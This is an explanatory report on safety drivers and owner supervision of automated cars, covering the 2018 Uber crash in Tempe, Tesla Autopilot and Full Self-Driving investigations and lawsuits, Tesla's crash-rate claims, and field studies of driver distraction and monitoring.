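At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than the 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared) that Uber's software allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the driver took over first. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert Vasquez when the delay began.

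After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. Early accounts differ slightly because they rely on preliminary findings. METRO Magazine, for example, reports that 1.3 seconds before impact the system determined that it needed emergency braking, and that it was not designed to alert the driver.

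Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. It was roughly 73 feet from her 1.2 seconds before impact, so an immediate full-strength stop might just have avoided her.

### How Vasquez became the only safeguard

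The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could warn the driver about a pedestrian and then brake. It worked when a person was driving but turned off whenever Uber's software took control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic because Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track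 with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber's remaining protection was a person with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. Vasquez had started her training as the second person and switched to working alone on 25 October. Other developers, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

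The second person had other work to do and might not have seen Herzberg either. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that the driver kept looking down, and might have discouraged it.

### What the cabin camera recorded

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. At the 45 mph limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

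She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no interaction near the time of the crash. Before the drive, the camera recorded her placing a phone in the console, out of view. Her account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip. Tempe police identified the show as the talent contest *The Voice*, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

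Uber could have discovered this behaviour earlier, because the same camera had been recording its drivers. But supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

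### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that three failings at Uber contributed:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the safety drivers
- inadequate measures against automation complacency.

It attributed all three to a poor safety culture (an organisation's attitudes and habits in managing risk). Uber's unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety.

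Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk also contributed. Tests found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away and signs prohibited crossing, but the median had brick paving that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the paving with rocks.

The final contributing factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation. The state relied on the safety driver almost as heavily as Uber did, and a company that tested with a person in the car did not have to apply for permission or explain how it would keep that person attentive. An order the governor issued on 1 March 2018 did require companies testing empty cars to confirm in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition.

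### The criminal case

The NTSB doesn't determine blame or legal liability, so prosecutors had to decide separately whether anyone had committed a crime. The case would normally have gone to the Maricopa County attorney's office, but it had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, took the case for that reason, as Polk (2019) explained in a letter of 4 March. Her office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and, as Jones Day notes, didn't explain further. She recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

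Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Completing probation could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour. In Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), safety advocates objected that charging only the driver left out her employer, the car's designers and those responsible for the road.

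### Neglect, or a predictable result?

The case for individual neglect rests on what Vasquez knew and chose to do. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and knew that Uber banned phones. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The vigilance decrement doesn't fully explain her conduct either, because she repeatedly looked away from the road rather than missing things while watching it.

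She would also have had time to act. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. By that calculation, an attentive driver would not have had to respond instantly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to do so.

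That estimate may be too generous for a safety driver. Someone driving an ordinary car brakes on seeing a person in the road, but a safety driver must also decide whether the software is about to brake, and Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Waiting to find out could easily use up a second or more of the 1.9 seconds. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion about Vasquez contradicts the agency's own account of how poorly people supervise automation.

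The other interpretation is that Uber gave one person a job that people do badly, then removed most of the safeguards that might have caught her lapse. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez's own trips had given her little reason to expect a serious crash. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described the crash as "predictable and avoidable". Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the job would be for its drivers, according to Streetsblog USA.

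An incident earlier in the drive supports part of this view. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alarm, but the software gave her no useful one about Herzberg. Volvo's system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less time than she had taken to respond earlier, so automatic braking mattered as well.

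It is harder to say how typical Vasquez was. The job itself was probably the main problem if many of Uber's drivers watched videos at work, but her own choice matters more if almost none did. Uber caught 18 drivers using phones, so she was not the only one, but the company checked too rarely to know how common it was. Either way, Uber had 254 drivers in Tempe alone and needed protection against the few who would break the rule. Her neglect best explains why nobody was watching the road that night, but Uber's decisions meant that one person's neglect was enough to cause a death.

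### How test-driver practice changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat recorded events and watched the road. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

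The company also relied less on the driver. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber's software kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as quickly. In its simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers can design for a crash once they know how it happened, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how the car would handle a different one.

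Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked companies to put a second person in the front or give a lone driver enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but by November 2019 all six companies testing in the state had one, and all were using two people. Arizona had added no requirements for cars with a safety driver by then, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

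These measures address the weaknesses the crash exposed, but there is little evidence about how well they work. The NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether state rules make testing safer, and said only that Uber's second person and live monitoring "begin" to address the oversight problem. It also urged NHTSA to require safety plans from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to check that the plans include adequate monitoring of safety drivers. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed recommendations on automated vehicles that needed action from NHTSA and others.

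## Owners as supervisors: Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla owners do much the same job as Uber's safety drivers, who had weeks of training and were paid to watch the road. The owners are unpaid and usually get no more training than a few warnings on a screen. Federal investigators have studied hundreds of Tesla crashes, and in many of them the driver had several seconds to act but did nothing.

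### What the systems do

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route, changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights on city streets.

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems, so the owner must keep watching and be ready to take over without warning. According to Hindustan Times, Tesla says on its website that the features require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous.

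FSD costs $99 a month in the US, according to Digital Trends. In early 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars in the US, but many older ones still have it. For years the cars monitored drivers only by sensing a slight turning force on the steering wheel. Since 2024 the main check has been a camera in the cabin.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Less than two years later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, an Apple engineer on his way to work, died in hospital.

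The figures below come mainly from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| | Williston, May 2016 | Mountain View, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react | At least 10.4 seconds | 5.9 seconds from the car's turn to impact |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Autopilot | Not detected for the last 6 seconds |
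| Hands-on warnings | Seven visual, six followed by a chime | Two visual, one followed by a chime, in the last 19 minutes |
| Collision warning | None | None |
| Driver's braking or steering | None | None |
| Driver's activity | Unknown | Probably a phone game |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 71 mph |

The Williston driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Earlier in the trip he had touched the wheel only after a warning. Each touch reset the warning sequence, and drivers could do this as often as they liked. The software also worked on a highway with crossing traffic, although Tesla told owners in the manual to use Autosteer only on roads with entry and exit ramps.

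The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him go so long without paying attention.

In Mountain View the automation itself created the danger. The car was approaching an exit lane that splits from the main road, leaving a widening triangle of tarmac that ends at a barrier. When the car was about 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer turned it left into the triangle. Two seconds later the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph the driver had set. In a statement soon after the crash, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), Tesla said the driver had had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view.

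The hands-on check could not have helped, because on that kind of road the first visual warning came after three minutes without force on the wheel, and the driver's hands had been off it for six seconds. Phone records show that a game was active on his phone and that data use in the last 11.5 minutes was typical of online play.

He also knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had written to a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier "again". The car's data show two earlier swerves, apparently at the same spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the car within two seconds. Even a driver who knows about a fault like this has to be watching the road to correct it in time.

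A working crash cushion would most likely have saved his life, but an earlier collision had crushed the one at the barrier, and the state had not replaced it. Tesla settled his family's lawsuit in April 2024.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to suitable roads and find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. By 2020, it classed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

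### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation after the Williston crash and closed it without identifying a defect trend. It opened another in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the collisions with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 collisions with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of these drivers had received no warning during the stretch of Autopilot use that led up to the crash. The car's check for hands on the wheel was therefore probably not measuring whether drivers were paying attention.

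The full investigation closed on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489. It set aside most of those because the evidence was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The 489 also include 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD, so the main findings are about Autopilot.

In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In another 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally turned off Autosteer.

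For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The results are in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

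The hazard was therefore visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%. A car at 70 mph travels about 510 feet in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 360 feet to stop. But in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

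Hesitation can't explain most of these cases, because a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake should still brake before the final second. Some owners may have waited in this way, as Uber's safety drivers had to.

The investigation is weaker evidence of how often owners stop watching, because NHTSA studied crashes and so missed drivers who looked up in time to brake and avoid one. The agency also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems, and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that worked in so many places.

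NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded to steering. Drivers who adjusted the car's position by hand felt resistance, and their steering then turned Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested accepted the driver's steering and resumed afterwards. Tesla's design can discourage the driver involvement that Level 2 requires.

### The recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. Digital Trends reports that Tesla issued the recall voluntarily, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made visual warnings more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and suspended it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

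When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query into whether the update was adequate. Cars with the new software had crashed, and the agency's tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to October 2026 lists no outcome, so the query appears to still be open after two and a half years.

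The delay may be partly because the question has become harder to answer. A wireless update can reach almost every car within weeks, but that doesn't show whether it works. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, which is harder now that Tesla has changed how it monitors drivers and moved many of them from Autopilot to FSD.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

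NHTSA has two large inquiries into FSD. The first concerns reduced visibility, such as in fog, sun glare or dust. Tesla's cars depend on cameras, and the software is supposed to detect when the camera view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA began examining this in October 2024 and upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

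A fault of this kind removes the warning when the driver most needs it, because the system does not alert the driver if it fails to detect that its own view is poor. The car may continue at full speed. The driver has to notice that the road ahead is hard to see and realise that the system's view may be poor too.

The other inquiry, which opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) counts 58 reported incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. These errors can leave even an attentive owner very little time to react. A car that suddenly sets off from a red light, for example, may be in the junction within two seconds.

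Crashes at emergency scenes, which prompted the Autopilot investigation, have continued. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and flashing lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

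If his account is true, the software drove the car into a marked closure, and the driver monitoring failed to get a sleeping man to respond or to stop the car in time. Tesla warns in its manual that the camera check doesn't work in poor lighting, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. But investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's software version. Drivers' accounts of what the car was doing can be wrong, as a fatal crash in Texas four months earlier had shown.

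### What "engaged" means in a crash report

The Standing General Order requires companies to report serious Level 2 crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in that time. If its driver turned the system off, changed lanes and had a serious crash within those 30 seconds, the company would still have to report it.

The wide window captures crashes in which the system shut off just before impact. In the 16 emergency-scene and maintenance-vehicle crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. If companies had to report only crashes in which the system was on at the moment of contact, many such cases could go unreported. The rule therefore helps identify crashes to investigate, but a report filed under it does not establish who was steering or braking.

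To determine that, investigators need a second-by-second record like the one from Mountain View, which shows when Autosteer turned the car, when it accelerated and that the driver did nothing. The public files seldom contain this. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in October 2025 that the news site Electrek matched to federal reports. In each case, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Model 3 had stopped in a live motorway lane and a lorry or pickup truck ran into it. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as verified as engaged and the car's speed as zero.

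The cars may have stopped because the software braked for something that wasn't there, or because the driver braked. Autopilot also stops the car in its lane, with the hazard lights flashing, when a driver ignores every warning, so a car with an unconscious driver could have stopped without any software fault. That design would still be open to criticism, because a car stopped on a motorway at night is in great danger. Tesla withheld the crash narrative, software version and operating area from both reports as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

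NHTSA has separately closed an inquiry into Teslas that suddenly slowed at high speed with nothing ahead, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (NHTSA). That finding doesn't help much in assessing these two cases, because the cars stopped completely.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) added three fatal US crashes from similarly redacted records. AP reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations over the past decade into crashes that may have involved Tesla's driver assistance. *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* (Emirates 24/7) reports about two dozen deaths in crashes where investigators suspected the system was in use. These totals include cases in which the system was off or did not cause the crash, so they don't show how many deaths the software caused.

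### When the driver overrides the car

Drivers can also cause a crash by overriding part of the automation, sometimes by accident.

In the 111 crashes in which drivers accidentally turned off Autosteer, a firm enough push on the wheel stopped the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Because the speed stays steady, a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily believe that everything is still working.

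Pressing the accelerator causes the opposite problem. It overrides Autopilot's cruise control, including its braking for traffic ahead, while Autosteer keeps steering. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a man driving a Model S on Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

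The driver settled with the victims, and their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road and overridden the cruise control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let owners use it on roads it was not designed for.

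In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and its next step is the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

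The verdict shows that an override does not automatically clear the manufacturer. A jury can accept that the driver's foot stopped the car from braking and still blame the company for his belief that it would brake. The 33% figure reflects how jurors divided responsibility between the parties, and does not measure how much Autopilot contributed.

The Texas crash involved a much stronger override. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, near Houston, went straight where the road ended at a junction, and crashed through the brick wall of a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving software and had passed out.

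According to the NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July 2026, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the pedal stayed down even after the impact.

The data make it unlikely that the software chose that speed, but they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. He might have lost consciousness and slumped onto the accelerator, pressed it when he meant to brake, or wanted to go faster. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, his phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", but that alone does not establish what he intended that evening. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal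 crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter and Avila's family sued. The NTSB had not determined a cause.

Katy also raises the question of when a car should resist a driver's command. Drivers need to be able to override the software, for example to get out of the path of a lorry. But a driver almost never wants to accelerate fully towards a house at the end of a street, and a car that can detect the end of the road could at least sound an alarm or limit its power. It is hard to decide how much certainty to require before the software refuses a command, because a wrong refusal could also kill someone.

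### Tesla's claim that supervised cars are safer

Tesla says its cars crash far less often with the automation on. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, about a ninth of the US average rate of one per 702,000 miles. In November 2025 it said that cars using FSD had about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average.

Tesla's figure and the US average in the ninefold comparison appear to count different kinds of crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published rates generally count only crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The US average of one crash per 702,000 miles implies about 4.6 million crashes a year, several times the number in which airbags deploy. Based on the 18% share and national totals for 2022, an average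 car would have an airbag crash every 1.7 to 3 million miles, depending on how many vehicles' airbags deploy in each crash. Tesla's advantage would then shrink from ninefold to between twofold and fourfold.

That correction is rough and may be too large, because Tesla also counts crashes in which only the seat-belt tensioners fired. Tesla may miss some crashes, too. It learns of most crashes through the car's mobile connection, which fails if there is no signal or the impact destroys the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the company's system had not reported.

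A better comparison uses Tesla's own figure for drivers who were not using Autopilot, one crash per 993,000 miles. Both figures count crashes the same way. They also both come from Teslas, which matters because the average American car is much older and less likely to have automatic braking. Drivers using Autopilot still went farther between crashes, but 6.4 times as far instead of nine.

Much of the remaining difference may come from where people use Autopilot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, with or without automation. If 90% of the Autopilot miles are on motorways, the rate with Autopilot is 0.65. If only 20% of the other miles are on motorways, the rate without it is 1.7. Autopilot would appear 2.6 times safer even though it prevented no crashes. The real effect could be larger or smaller. It is probably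 smaller for FSD, since owners also use it in cities. But they still choose when to turn it on, and may drive themselves in snow or on confusing roads.

Tesla attributes a crash to the automation if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This is sensible because it includes most last-moment takeovers. But 12 of the 55 accidental steering overrides that NHTSA studied in detail led to a crash five seconds or more later. Tesla might therefore count those crashes as having happened without Autopilot.

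Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the car and its driver together rather than the car alone. Digital Trends describes an owner who said that FSD did not slow for a railway crossing in fog as a train passed, and that he swerved at the last moment. He still crashed, but if he had avoided it entirely, Tesla's figures would have counted the drive only as miles without a crash. To test the company's claim, researchers would need Tesla's mileage and crashes by type of road, car and driver, along with records of when drivers took over, which Tesla does not publish.

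### The dispute over names

Critics have long argued that Tesla's product names encourage owners to stop supervising. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the car too much. It noted that other carmakers use words such as "assist" and "team". By then Tesla was adding "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both names had misled consumers in breach of state law. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing. It dropped the threat of suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

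Tesla offered to rename FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the existing name misleading. It has not changed the name in the United States.

There is some evidence that a system's name affects what drivers expect of it. IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers in 2019 and found that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with a third or less for four other makers' systems. Most respondents did not own the cars, though, and owners know more about a system than its name. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he had seen Autopilot steer towards the barrier before.

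For owners, the car's daily behaviour and the company's other messages may matter more than its written instructions. In December 2025 someone asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using FSD. He replied that they could, "depending on context of surrounding traffic", although almost every US state bans texting at the wheel. A driver who acted on that answer would be looking at a phone when Tesla's written instructions require full attention.

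## How drivers' attention changes in partly automated cars: studies on public roads

Crash investigations miss drivers who look away from the road but don't crash. To study ordinary trips, researchers have lent volunteers partly automated (Level 2) cars fitted with cameras, and have recorded Tesla owners on motorways. Many of these drivers handled phones and screens more, or looked away for longer, while the automation was on. But the samples are small, and the studies measured distraction rather than crashes, so they can't show how much danger this distraction adds.

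### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist feature controls its speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must keep hold of the wheel.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten volunteers. At the start, they were about as likely to use electronics or let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely to do so as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

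Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed the data from those ten drivers as group A and added 19 more drivers. Group B drove after a software update that kept the automatic steering on more continuously. Group C drove after a second update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and noted when a driver was handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on these tasks.

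| Group | Weeks 1–2, unassisted | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, unassisted | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 25.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than off, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. In the second fortnight, they were more distracted with it on. From the start, Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks.

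Some of these figures come from very little driving, as the last column shows. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, drinking or grooming. One or two long meals could account for most of that time. There is far more data for group C, but the difference between its assisted and unassisted driving is statistically clear only in the first two weeks.

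The reason group C differed is also unclear. Its drivers had newer software, but the researchers also recruited people who drove more on motorways, and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits than its limits. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Reagan and others as evidence that drivers do other things more often when the automatic steering cuts out less often. That would fit automation complacency, but the Boston groups differed in too many ways to establish it as the reason.

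Drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on, so some of the distraction during assisted driving might otherwise have happened during unassisted driving. For example, a driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch the system on first. Such a shift would still matter if the driver then took longer to eat or missed something that the car could not handle.

### Where Tesla drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021) examines 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off in ordinary motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than off. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances off the road with Autopilot on, presumably to mirrors and instruments.

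A companion paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic. As soon as they turned Autopilot on, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and the share of driving with no hands on the wheel rose by 32%. The vigilance decrement can't explain such an immediate change. These owners had probably already decided how much they could leave to the car, while Volvo's first-time users were still working that out.

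In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their partly automated cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation turned itself off, drivers' glances at the road became shorter and drivers repeatedly switched between looking at the road and the instrument display, perhaps to find out what the system was doing. Drivers most need to watch the road at that moment, so a confusing display could be dangerous.

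### How driver monitoring works

The steering-wheel sensors that Tesla long relied on measure turning force, or torque. They may miss hands resting still on the wheel, and they can't detect where the driver is looking, so someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel can pass the check.

A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive. Ford relies on this camera in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, which works on certain mapped motorways. On other roads the driver must hold the wheel, and the car also checks steering torque.

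If a BlueCruise driver keeps looking away, the car responds in steps:

1. After five seconds it shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the warning is at first only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. Finally the car brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a complete stop, depending on whether it can detect the lane markings.

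In the 2022 car, a 0.2-second look at the road was normally enough to restart the five-second timer. In that time, a driver can see that there is a road ahead but may not notice that a vehicle on it has stopped.

Drivers can look through the windscreen for a long time without concentrating on the road. They may be daydreaming, or they may see a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it, as the NTSB notes, citing research by Victor and others (2018). The camera records the same gaze in both cases. Ford's camera system also does not try to detect drowsiness or drunkenness, and drivers have found ways to evade both torque and camera checks.

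### What drivers learn from reminders

The second IIHS and MIT study of 2024 tested how people respond to such warnings over time. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored drivers only through steering torque, as Teslas did before the 2023 recall and the move to a cabin camera.

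The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every 3.2 miles. Roughly half the time, they already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. Because drivers so often get the warning while holding the wheel, they may learn to respond automatically, without changing what they are doing.

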